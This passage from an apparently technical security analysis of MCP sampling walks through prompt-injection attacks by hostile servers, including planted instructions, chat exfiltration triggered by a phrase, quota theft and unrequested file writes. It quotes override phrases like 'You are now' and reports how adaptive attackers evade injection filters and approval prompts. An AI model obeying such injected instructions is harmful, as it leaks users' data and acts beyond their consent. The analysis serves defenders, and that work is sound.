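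Unit 42 describes the result as a lasting compromise that affects the entire session, but the published evidence is one follow-up answer. It does not show whether the assistant would still talk like a pirate twenty questions later, or after the host had shortened a long conversation to fit the context window. A new conversation should end the effect, since the planted text stays in the old one, unless the assistant saved the instruction somewhere that later sessions load, such as a memory feature or a project's instruction file. Unit 42 did not test that case.

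Pirate speech works well in a demonstration because anyone can see it. It is a poor stand-in for a real attack, though, because the user would notice it at once and the model has little reason to refuse. An attacker would more likely want the assistant to recommend a particular software package or leave a security flaw out of its reviews. The effects of those instructions are harder to notice, but a model might well decline to write them in step 1 or to follow them in step 4. Unit 42 suggests that more sophisticated instructions could make the assistant dangerous, but did not test any.

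### Does the attacker need sampling for this?

The pirate instruction probably did not need a sampling call to reach the host conversation. A hostile server writes its own tool results, so it could have put the instruction there directly. The host's model cannot distinguish a sentence in a tool result that came from a language model from one that came from the server's code. Unit 42 did not test the same instruction in the same copilot without the sampling call. It would very likely have worked on at least some models, since Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 followed instructions in a tool response every time in tests by Birhan and colleagues.

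Maloyan and Namiot found that sampling attacks succeeded more often than instructions in tool responses. This does not answer the objection, because the paper does not report sending the same instruction by both routes.

An attacker who wants to plant a fixed instruction does better to have the server write it directly into its tool result than to use sampling, which adds several points where the attack can fail. A user or filter at the host may catch the sampling request. The model may refuse to write the planted text, or may change it. The host can then check the completion before returning it to the server.

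In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a more damaging attack, also without sampling, in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*. The malicious server offered a tool that posed as a spelling and compliance checker. The tool's description instructed the model to call it as soon as an everyday phrase such as "thank you" appeared in the chat, and to pass along the entire conversation, including the output of other tools. Hosts load tool descriptions when they connect to a server, so the model had these instructions before the user had called any tool. When the phrase came up, the server received every message up to that point.

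Trail of Bits notes that an attacker could choose a trigger that picks out valuable chats, such as a number formatted like a bank account number. The attack would stay inactive in other chats, making it harder to detect. The post gives no success rate and does not name the host or the model. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a paper on automating attacks through tool descriptions, cites earlier work in which existing injection methods succeeded far less often in tool descriptions than in tool results. But a hostile server controls both and can use whichever works.

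Trail of Bits extracted the whole conversation, whereas Unit 42 changed the assistant's tone. By default, a sampling call cannot see the conversation, so turning sampling off would not stop the Trail of Bits attack, which is the more serious of the two.

### What sampling may still add

The objection is strong, but it covers only how the instruction is delivered. Sampling also gives the server a language model, which could help an attacker prepare the text.

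| What sampling may give the attacker | How to get it without sampling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction adapted to the user's file or question | The server's own code, or a model the attacker pays for | No test; Unit 42 planted a fixed instruction |
| Wording by the model that will later read it | The same model through the attacker's own account | No comparison with text the server wrote |
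| A chance to try out instructions on the user's model | The same model through the attacker's own account | No test |
| Model work at the user's expense | None | Unit 42's first demonstration |

A fixed instruction has to suit every user, whereas a model that has just read the user's source file could present the instruction as part of a review of that file, with the right function names. A reader or a filter would then find it harder to spot. This seems the most plausible advantage of the four, but the server also has the file and could send it to its own model.

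An attacker would save little money by using the client's model. At GitHub's late-2026 rates, GPT-6 Luna could read 2,000 tokens of code and write a 100-token instruction for about $0.00025, or $2.50 a day for 10,000 users at one call each. Avoiding an account with a model provider may be a stronger motive. The attacker would have no API key for investigators to trace, and a provider that noticed the misuse would find it in the user's account.

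A server might benefit from having the user's own model word its instructions, because a model might more readily follow text that resembles its own writing. This is more speculative, and nobody seems to have tested it with MCP. More plausibly, a server could use sampling to try out instructions. It would send several versions in separate requests, check which one the model follows, and return that one to the host conversation. The test would be imperfect because a sampling call normally lacks the host conversation's system prompt and tools. The series of odd requests would also appear in any log the host keeps.

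An honest server can also pass on an attacker's instruction. Suppose a server summarises web pages through sampling, and a page's author has hidden an instruction in it. The model may copy the instruction into its summary, which the server then returns to the chat. This attacker cannot write the tool result directly, so the objection does not apply. But without sampling, the server might have returned the full page, including the hidden instruction. Summarising could also remove the instruction, and there seem to be no measurements of which happens more often.

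### Data that a request can ask for

The server receives the completion, so anything the host adds to a sampling call can leak to it. The host adds nothing by default, but the server can use the `includeContext` field to request its own context (`thisServer`) or context from every server connected to the host (`allServers`).

For example, a user might connect a mail server and a weather server. The weather server could then send a sampling request with `includeContext` set to `allServers` and a prompt instructing the model to repeat the context it received. If the host adds the user's mail to that context, the completion will contain the mail and go to the weather server, which should not have access to it. This can happen without any flaw in the software.

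This conflicts with the Model Context Protocol architecture's principle that servers should not see into one another, and with a principle on the overview page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) that users should control what results a server can see. The specification lets the client resolve the conflict, including by ignoring the field. It gives the example of a client that limits what it adds to avoid exposing sensitive information.

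The meaning of "context" is unclear. It could cover tool results, documents that a server has offered to the host, or the messages around them. In *Sampling With Tools*, the proposal behind the next version of the feature, Chafik (2025) calls the definition ambiguous and thinks this may have discouraged developers from supporting sampling. He also suggests that the field may have meant something close to permission to use the servers' tools. A host developer who read "context" broadly could have sent part of the user's chat with a `thisServer` request, which sounds harmless because the context supposedly came from that server.

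In November 2025 the maintainers discouraged both `thisServer` and `allServers` and tied them to a separate capability, `sampling.context`, that clients must declare. The Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features now lists both values for removal, no later than sampling itself. An early version of Chafik's proposal would have required an error when a server used them with a client that had not declared the capability, but the final version crosses this out. Servers still SHOULD NOT use the values with such a client, but a hostile server can break this rule, so the protection depends on the host ignoring the field.

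Most hosts probably ignore `includeContext`. Model Context Protocol's *sampling and roots*, a page for Python developers, tells them not to use the field and says "almost no client declares" the capability. Nobody seems to have published a case of data theft through `includeContext`. None of Unit 42's demonstrations took anything from the chat, and Van Gent lists data theft among the reasons removing sampling improves security but gives no example.

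A host can also carry data from one sampling call into another. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification states that hosts and servers SHOULD NOT retain a request's messages for later requests. If a host retained them, a second server could ask the model about text the first server had sent, and an instruction from the first server could affect the second server's completion.

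Conversation data can still leak when a client ignores `includeContext`. If a tool result brings a malicious instruction into the chat, the assistant may follow it and include earlier messages the next time it calls the hostile server's tool. The server then receives those messages as an ordinary tool argument, as in Trail of Bits' attack, rather than through the sampling call. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this combination with sampling, and here too an attacker could skip the sampling call.

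### The file in Unit 42's third demonstration

Unit 42's third demonstration aimed at an action instead of an answer. The request for a summary now carried a hidden instruction to call `writeFile`, a tool that writes text to a local file. The copilot called the tool and saved the complete response on the user's machine. The response did mention the file, but inside the summary, where a user would probably miss it. (The article gives the file two different names, so the text and the screenshots may come from different runs.)

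It is unclear whether the model requested the tool call during the sampling call or the assistant made it afterwards, when it read the tool result. The article attributes the call to the copilot, which suggests the second. In that case, the host's usual permission check for tools should have applied. According to Unit 42, the user gave no explicit consent, but the article does not describe the copilot's permission settings, so readers cannot tell whether a stricter setting would have stopped the call.

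The bigger problem is that the malicious server supplied `writeFile`, so the copilot ran the attacker's code when it called the tool. A server on the user's machine usually runs with the user's file permissions, so this one could probably have written the same file without involving a model. The demonstration shows that text in a sampling request can lead to a tool call the user did not ask for, but not that the attacker gained any access from it.

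Unit 42 notes that another server, such as the widely used filesystem server, could have supplied the tool. That version would have been more convincing, but the researchers did not report running it.

### When a tool call crosses a boundary

A tool call matters for security when the tool can do something a hostile server cannot do alone. Whether it can depends on where the server runs and who provides the tool.

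| Where the hostile server runs | Tool that the model calls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's machine, unrestricted | The server's own file tool | Nothing, since the server can write the file itself |
| On the user's machine, unrestricted | A file tool of the host or another server | Usually little |
| On the internet, or in a local sandbox | The server's own file tool | Nothing, since the tool runs where the server runs |
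| On the internet, or in a local sandbox | A file tool of the host or another server | Access to the user's files |
| Anywhere | A mail, database or code-hosting tool with its own login | Whatever that login allows |

The exception to the last row is an unrestricted server on the user's machine, which may be able to find other tools' login details on the disk and use them without going through the model. For a remote server, though, the host's model may be the only way to reach the user's files or mail. This kind of attack is therefore riskiest for a user who connects an unfamiliar remote server to a host that already has powerful local tools.

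Attacks can also cross these boundaries without sampling. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a collection of attacks for testing agents, includes a medical article search tool whose description contains a hostile instruction. The agent follows it by opening a file of personal information with a separate file-reading tool and writing the user's phone number to a location the attacker chose.

Maloyan and Namiot measured attacks in which one server's output led the model to misuse another server. These succeeded 61.3% of the time over MCP, against 19.7% with direct function calls. In a related test with one hostile server, the success rate rose from 47.8% when it was the only server to 78.3% when there were five. These figures share the paper's other weaknesses, but the increase with more servers is plausible because each one gives the model more tools to misuse. The paper counts these attacks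 separately from its sampling attacks.

If a hostile instruction reaches the assistant in the host conversation, the danger comes mostly from the tools available there. Sampling would add a more direct route only if the model could use those tools during the sampling call.

### Sampling with tools

Since November 2025, a sampling request can include tools. In the standard design this doesn't create that route, because the server defines and runs the tools, and the model only generates calls to them.

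The Model Context Protocol specification uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris and London. The server sends the question with a definition of a tool called `get_weather`, which consists of a name, a description and the inputs the tool takes. The model replies with two requests to use the tool, one for each city. The client passes these to the server, which looks up the weather with its own code and sends the results back in its next sampling request. This exchange repeats until the model writes an answer.

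The host runs only the model in this loop. If a hostile server defines a tool called `delete_files`, the model's request to use it goes back to that server, which could already delete any files within its reach. *Support tool callbacks in MCP sampling* (EronWright, 2026) shows how a host can enforce this. Its draft code for Docker's agent gives the model the server's tools but attaches an empty function to each, so the host has nothing to execute. It also allows at most 64 tools and 32 tool calls.

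The empty function guards against a plausible programming mistake. Many hosts already have code that takes a tool request from the model, looks up the tool by name and runs it. If a developer reused that code for sampling, the host could run its own `writeFile` whenever a server defined a tool with the same name, giving the server a direct way to write to the user's files. There is no public report of a host with this flaw, but a developer could easily check for it.

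Sampling with tools adds some risk in its standard form. The tool definitions in a sampling request apply only to that request and need not match the tools the server has registered with the host, so an administrator who reviewed the registered tools before approving the server may never have seen these definitions. A server can also require the model to call a tool, which forces the reply into a fixed format that a program can process without a person reading it.

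More importantly, sampling lets a hostile server run a whole agent on the user's model. A program that steals files normally follows fixed rules about what to look for. A server on the user's machine could instead define tools for searching the machine and use the model to choose which documents to steal. None of this has to enter the host conversation, so an assistant's resistance to instructions in tool results would offer no protection. The model in the sampling call might refuse, and the attacker could do the same thing with a paid model account. But with sampling, the user would pay, and network monitoring would show only the host's normal traffic to its model provider until the stolen files left the machine. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this attack through MCP sampling.

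Chafik's proposal also lists possible extensions to the standard design. In one, the client would run other servers' tools during a sampling call, and the user would choose which tools to allow in the approval dialog. Chafik warns that a user who allowed a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails, and that a classifier might be needed to prevent such leaks. A host can add this extension to its own sampling support without changing the protocol, so a security reviewer cannot tell from the specification alone whether a product includes it.

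## Human approval of sampling requests

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that users review both the request and the completion, which gives them a chance to stop an attack. A user who notices an odd last paragraph in a request for a code summary could delete that paragraph, approve the rest and still get the summary.

### What a reviewer needs to see

| Attack | What the reviewer can find in the request | What the reviewer can find in the completion |
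|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The instruction itself, if the host displays every field in readable form | Only its effect |
| Quota theft by padding | The order for extra text | The extra text, after the user has paid for it |
| Quota theft by a loop | One more ordinary request, unless the host shows a running total | One more ordinary reply |
| Instruction planted in the host conversation | The order to write it | The planted sentence |
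| Tool call during sampling | The tools on offer | The call, with the inputs the model chose |

A user who read Unit 42's requests to the end could have stopped all three demonstrated attacks, because each instruction was written in plain language. But a reviewer can't judge text encoded in Base64 or written in invisible characters unless the host decodes it or at least marks where it appears.

Users can avoid paying for a padded completion only by reviewing the request and rejecting it, because the provider charges for the completion before they see it. They can still refuse to send the completion to the server, which stops an operator who wanted the text but not one who wanted to run up the bill.

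Some attacks are visible only in the completion. Suppose a host adds context from other servers to a sampling call, and a weather server asks the model to suggest clothes for the user's upcoming plans. The request looks reasonable until the completion mentions a hospital appointment, which shows the reviewer that the request exposed the user's mail. The same can happen with tool calls. A server might ask the model to pick the documents most relevant to the user's work, and only the model's reply names the files. The completion can also reveal an instruction that the reviewer could not read in the request, because the model may respond to an encoded instruction in plain English.

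In other cases, a problem is simply easier to spot in the completion than in the request. Few people would find an instruction that a third party has hidden in a long web page included in the request, but they might notice it if the model copies it into a three-sentence summary.

Neither review covers what the server does next. After a user approves a harmless completion, the server can add its own instruction to the tool result. To stop that, someone would have to check the tool result before it enters the host conversation. Preventing the file write in Unit 42's third demonstration would require a check at a different point, when the host is about to run `writeFile`. Unit 42 recommends explicit user approval for any tool execution, which would work whether or not the instruction came through sampling.

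### Counting the approvals

In the specification's diagram of sampling with tools, the user reviews each model call twice, approving first the request and then the response. One round of tool use takes two model calls and so needs four approvals: the initial request, the model's tool calls, the follow-up request with the tool results, and the final answer. At that rate, a loop of 20 model calls needs 40 approvals, all inside a single tool call that the user may have thought of as one step. A host that allows only five sampling requests per tool call would still ask the user ten times.

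Reading sampling requests is a bigger burden on users than clicking to approve them. In the 20-call loop priced earlier, the requests contain 325,000 tokens, or roughly 250,000 words. A user reading at 250 words a minute would need almost 17 hours to read them all in full. Most of that text is history repeated from earlier requests. If the host showed only what was new in each request, the total would fall to about 30,500 tokens, which would still take an hour and a half to read.

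A host could skip most of the approval dialogs by showing the user only the first request and the last completion, but a hostile server would then put its instruction in the second request.

Van Gent lists human approval among the complications that kept client developers from adopting sampling. For developers who did adopt it, the obvious way to simplify approval is to ask the user once per server instead of once per request.

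### What per-server approval gives up

Under per-server approval, one dialog replaces the 40. The user judges the server as a whole, often before it has sent anything informative. The user may notice if a server has no obvious need for the model, such as one that converts currencies. But this approval does little against a malicious summariser, because summarising is a plausible reason to request access.

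It also assumes that the server will keep behaving as it did when it was approved. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often change what it does or what data it reaches without anyone approving the change, and that users usually don't learn of it. One of its examples is an attack on a WhatsApp integration that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. The malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use.

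That attack used a tool description, but the same switch is easier to hide with sampling. A host can save a tool description and compare it with the next version, whereas the text of a sampling request normally changes every time, along with the user's file or question. If the server runs on the internet, its operator can also change the prompts without shipping an update and send the hostile version to only a few users.

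Per-request approval would at least put the hostile text on the screen. Whether anyone would read it there is another matter.

### Current practice in Copilot and VS Code

According to VS Code's documentation as of November 2026, Copilot supports sampling with per-server approval, and only while the assistant is working on a user's message (an active turn). The documentation, written for server developers, does not specify what the approval dialog shows, how long an approval lasts or whether a server update cancels it. A security team would have to determine these by testing.

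Copilot also has a mode called Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions and work until the task is finished, according to GitHub (2026). Sampling in Autopilot requires prior approval. This is a sensible rule as far as it goes, since an agent working alone apparently cannot give a new server access to the model. But a server that the user approved last month can send requests while nobody is at the keyboard. Copilot treats elicitation, the MCP feature by which a server asks the user for information, more strictly and cancels such requests in Autopilot. (It has little choice, because elicitation needs a person to answer.)

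The older Local harness, due to be removed in February 2027, also asks the user to authorise a server's access to models. Its model restrictions and request log reduce the risk of relying on that single authorisation. The user can open the log under "Show Sampling Requests" to review recent requests from a server they approved long ago. The log can't stop requests that have already been made, but the user can remove the server after reviewing them.

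Copilot's command-line program gained sampling in March 2026. The release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0*, mention "user approval via a new review prompt". Flores, in *Copilot CLI Weekly*, wrote at the time that the user approves each request. VS Code's documentation instead describes per-server approval and states that the editor and the command-line program share one runtime. GitHub may have changed the behaviour between March and November, or Flores may have described the prompt loosely. Sending two requests from the same server and counting the dialogs would show whether a given version asks for approval per request or per server.

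The command-line program also has an `/allow-all` command (alias `/yolo`) that turns off permission prompts. Flores does not mention whether this includes prompts for sampling requests, so the same test is worth repeating with `/allow-all` on.

Security advisories are a poor guide to whether a product asks for consent. Approval is only a SHOULD in the specification, so a vendor can regard a host that never asks as working as designed and announce no vulnerability. Release notes are also worth reading. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a fault in how the program stored approvals. If a server's name matched one of Copilot's built-in permission types, which a hostile server could arrange by choosing its own name, approving that server's tools also approved Copilot's own requests of that type, such as shell commands. The fault concerned tools rather than sampling,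 but it shows how an approval can cover more than the user agreed to.

### Whether people read permission prompts

The available measurements concern permission for a coding agent to act, for example by running a shell command. None of them covers sampling requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve prompts carelessly, because if 97% of the commands were safe, users could approve 97% of the prompts by judging every one correctly.

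In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The result should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic published it to support making an automated check, called auto mode, the default in place of these prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless, though they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The article does not state whether testers were randomly assigned to see the dangerous command late, so the drop to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.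 Still, with a measured rate of 13.6%, the bias would have to be very large for the true rate to be reassuring.

A smaller experiment found people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on each action as it came up approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). The 238 actions work out to seven for each of 34 people. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which may explain part of the gap. The two studies also used different actions.

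In the same study, another group wrote its own permission rules in advance. In the first 94 valid submissions, that group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points), though only 16 of the 94 were in the rule-writing group. This suggests that people who decide in advance let more overreach through. It is only indirect evidence against per-server approval, because a written rule is more specific than a single "yes" to a server.

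Other research gives reasons for the low attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and that users don't necessarily understand a request they are shown. The wording and layout of a dialog also affect how people respond. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that a developer has to judge both what an operation would do and whether it fits the delegated task. It reports that no earlier study had examined how developers make these decisions for individual requests from coding agents.

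Users may be better or worse at spotting dangerous sampling requests than dangerous shell commands. Sampling requests are probably rarer in most hosts, so users would be less likely to approve them out of habit. But a dangerous command is usually one line, while a hidden instruction can sit below several hundred lines of source code. The danger is also harder to recognise, because many developers know what a command to delete a directory does, but few have a firm idea of what a normal summary prompt looks like. On balance, 13.6% seems more likely to be too high than too low for an instruction at the bottom of a long request.

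Even a low detection rate can help. If a server with 10,000 users hides an instruction in every request and only 1% of users notice, 100 people could report it. Approval could therefore expose a careless mass attack within days, if users have somewhere to report it. It would offer much less protection to a single targeted company, and none once everyone has approved the server permanently.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must be preference, since users can reject a safe plan, but plans also appear less often than commands and are written for people to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites evidence that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise by watching. Sampling may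 give them nothing to watch, so a host that uses per-server approval should at least show when a request is running and for which server.

### Making approval worth having

This evidence fairly clearly suggests that hosts should seldom ask for approval and should make each dialog easy to judge. As a middle course between the two kinds of approval, a host can let the user approve a server within limits, such as one tool, a few requests per call and a small daily budget, and ask again only when a request exceeds them. A hostile server can stay within these limits, which then cap the cost but not the influence of the text.

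The dialog has to contain the full text of the request, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Showing it all as one long block is almost as bad as shortening it, so the host should separate what the server wrote from what the user already knows. In Unit 42's demonstration, the host had passed the source code to the `code_summarizer` tool. A host could recognise that code in the sampling request, collapse it and show the rest, which was a short request for a summary followed by the attacker's instruction. If the server read the file itself, the host would need to read the same file to compare. However, collapsing the file's text also hides any instruction that a third party planted in it.

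The same comparison works for loops. The host can fold earlier turns that match its own record and show only the new ones.

The server's name helps only if it is reliable, so the host should display the name the user or administrator installed it under, along with the tool that triggered the request. The host should also attach the approval to an identifier that the server cannot choose, which would also have avoided the fault in Copilot's command-line program.

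The host can easily calculate an expected cost before the model runs, because it knows the prompt length, the model's price and the maximum reply length. For a 2,000-token request on Claude Fable 5.2, with replies capped at 2,000 tokens, the dialog could show "about 2 cents, at most 10". This estimate would reveal a huge prompt or an expensive model, and a running total for the server would reveal a loop. The estimate would not reveal a padded reply, which fits under the same maximum.

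Refusing a sampling request must not make the task fail, because users would then learn to approve requests. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, the client answers a refusal with an error, and the server can fall back on something simpler, such as returning the file without a summary. Under the July 2026 revision, the client can just stop, which leaves the tool call unfinished and gives the server no chance to try a fallback. The host should therefore tell its own model that the user declined, so that the assistant can read and summarise the file itself. The host should also remember the refusal for the rest of the turn, because the assistant may otherwise call the same tool again and bring back the same dialog.

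An approval should lapse when the server changes. For a server installed on the user's machine, the host can record the exact version or a fingerprint of the program's files and ask for approval again after an update. Frequent updates would bring back frequent dialogs, so a company may prefer to have an administrator review each new version once for everybody.

The host can't inspect the code that a remote server runs. It can watch for changes in the registered tools, and in the system prompt and tool definitions of sampling requests, which an honest server probably keeps fairly stable. An attacker who knows this will leave those fields unchanged and put the new instruction in the messages. Making approvals expire after, say, 30 days limits how long a forgotten one stays valid, but a remote server can still start sending malicious requests the day after the user renews the approval.

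## Filtering requests and replies, and isolating the call

A host that seldom asks the user for approval has to rely more on automatic checks. Unit 42 proposes checks before the prompt goes to the model and after the completion comes back.

A request filter would look for markers that open a system message or an instruction, attempts to give the model a new role ("You are now"), invisible characters and Base64. Fixed templates would separate the user's content from whatever the server adds. A completion filter would look for unexpected tool calls, links to malicious domains and standing instructions, such as sentences beginning "For all future requests", and would remove instruction-like phrases. A statistical check would flag servers whose requests use unusually many tokens or arrive unusually often.

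Unit 42 says in its summary that it will "examine and evaluate" such measures, but its article reports no tests of them, not even a rerun of its three attacks with a filter switched on.

### Why requests are hard to judge

Most prompt-injection filters are poorly suited to sampling requests, because they look for instructions where none belong, such as in a CV or a web page, and a sampling request is meant to contain instructions. The sample request in the Model Context Protocol specification has the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", so a filter that flags "You are" would flag it. A filter that flags only "You are now" would let it through, but an attacker can leave out "now".

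The instruction to write a story in Unit 42's first demonstration needed no suspicious wording. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested how well fifteen detectors (small models that classify text as an injection or not) and two general-purpose models prompted to act as judges find instructions of this kind. One test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code answers with attack text inserted. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, a detector called PIGuard caught 93% of the insertions that asked for an unrelated, harmless task, but its developers had trained it on BIPIA inputs. The next best caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. A second task is probably harder to detect in a sampling request, where it can be one more item in a list of tasks, than in an email, where it looks odd.

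Invisible characters are easier to filter, because a host can search for them exactly and delete them. It needs exceptions for Persian, several Indian scripts and some emoji, which use invisible joining characters legitimately. A host can also decode Base64 and scan the result, but it can't refuse every request containing Base64, because source files often include certificates or embedded images encoded this way. An attacker can always switch to an encoding the host doesn't decode.

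Templates would restrict the server more than scanning does, because the server would no longer write the task. The host would keep a list of approved prompts, such as "summarise this file in three points", each with a slot for data, and the server would choose a prompt and fill the slot. Sampling requests have no field for choosing a template, so the developers of the host and the server would have to agree on such a field. Templates also only suit tasks that someone foresaw.

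The text in a template's slot can still contain an instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of keeping a model on its task when the prompt contains untrusted text. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against spotlighting and 21% against sandwiching. When the attacker could keep rewriting the text, the rates rose to 99% and 95%. A template therefore stops a server from openly setting its own task, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from obeying an instruction in the data.

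### False alarms

Suppose a company's hosts handle 10,000 sampling requests, of which one is hostile. A filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The expected numbers are:

- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- hostile requests caught: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Each of these alarms has less than a 1% chance of being a real attack. The filter is far more useful on a server that already looks suspicious, for instance because its completions are much longer than its tool results.

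| Hostile requests in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

A host could therefore log alarms from ordinary servers and block requests only from suspect ones. Counting alarms per server also helps, because a server that hides an instruction in every request would set off this filter almost every time. But a harmless server that always uses the same wording may also set it off every time, so a high count justifies investigating the server rather than removing it automatically.

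A detection rate of 95% with 1% false alarms is close to PIGuard's result on the BIPIA benchmark (95.1%). On tool outputs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections at the same false-alarm rate. Across the fifteen detectors, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 0.5% to 82.2%.

At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Liu found that a detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark predicted its false-alarm rate on another fairly well, but that detection rates on one benchmark were a poor guide to those on another.

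Larger models also raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested sixteen models on spotting injections in web pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the task flagged 1.35% to 7.4% and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. Nobody seems to have published false-alarm rates for sampling requests, and they could well be higher, because harmless sampling requests are full of instructions.

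### Checking what comes back

A filter on the completion is easier to define because the host knows what the request asked for. A summary of source code, for example, should not need to tell an assistant how to behave for the rest of the conversation. The host can check exactly whether each tool call names a tool that the request offered. If the request offered none, any call is an error. The host can also flag web addresses that appear in the completion but not in the request.

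The filter should look for text addressed to the assistant, especially text about later turns. Removing every instruction-like phrase, as Unit 42 suggests, would also remove legitimate instructions to the user. For example, goose's database diagnosis included an instruction to create an index, and a code review consists largely of instructions to the programmer. Even the narrower filter will sometimes catch legitimate replies, such as a summary of a file that contains instructions for coding agents.

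A filter on the completion, like a human reviewer, can't check what the server adds afterwards. A hostile server could also ask the model to encode the planted sentence so that it gets past the filter, then decode it. The host therefore has to filter the tool result to protect the chat. That filter also covers instructions that never passed through sampling.

Checking the completion before it leaves is still worthwhile because it is the host's last chance to keep data from the server. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Secrets are easier to filter than standing instructions, because a host can search for a secret it already knows, such as an API key, but an attacker can phrase an instruction in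 countless ways.

Liu's results are more relevant to planted instructions because the detectors read tool outputs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on a second agent benchmark, but its developers had trained it on similar inputs. A filter tends to catch only the attacks its designers anticipated. On BIPIA, one of the prompted judges caught 1% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question, a category that would include pirate speech. That judge had been asked about actions, which may explain the low figure. Another detector, Sheltron, caught 87% of the same group.

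A host without a specialised detector could ask the user's own model to check the tool result in a separate call. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection in Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it. Such a check could catch instructions that the assistant would otherwise follow, but it requires an extra model call and can raise the false alarms described above.

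### Attackers who adapt to the filter

All of Liu's figures come from fixed attack texts, so Liu calls them upper bounds. A real attacker can rewrite a text until it gets through.

Nasr and colleagues allowed an automated attacker up to 800 tries per scenario and gave it each filter's score for its last attempt. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completed.

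| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The Protect AI rows leave out some attacks, so the difference between 81% and 75% doesn't mean the filter made things worse. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 tries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one.

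Work from 2026 points the same way:

- In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an automatic rewriter raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 missed from 59% to 99%. For the second version of Protect AI's detector, the share rose from 65% to 87%. The paper points out that evading a filter is not yet a successful attack, because the model still has to obey the rewritten text.
- Chen and colleagues attacked seven models without a filter in front of them. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, an automatic rewriter raised this to between 31% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 95% (Kimi K2).
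- *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), from an independent researcher's detection project, describes one detector that caught 19 of 20 attacks, then none of 20 once the attacker knew its design. This was a small preliminary test.

When a filter fails, the model behind it may still resist the attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, switched the filters off in their main tests to measure the models' own resistance. The most robust of seven models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries and 66% when it had 320. None of the other six resisted more than 10% at 320 tries. The 87% was against a copy of Argon, which resisted practically everything from a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the same number of tries.

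In a side test with Google's filters left on, an attacker limited to 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Filters and models together may therefore hold off an attacker who gets few attempts.

A limit of five requests per tool call would slow down a hostile server's attempts on the user's host, but the attacker can test attacks elsewhere, because several of these detectors are free to download and anyone can buy access to the popular models. A private rule that only one company's host applies is harder to test against.

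These tests also put hostile text in a web page or tool output, where it competed with the user's task. Those conditions are quite close to the ones a check on tool results would face, but the figures probably overstate how well request filters work, because a hostile sampling request need not compete with any other task. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a request filter should at least catch a server that copies a well-known attack text.

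### Isolating the sampling call

Isolation does not require the host to recognise an attack. The host runs every sampling request, honest or hostile, where it can reach very little:

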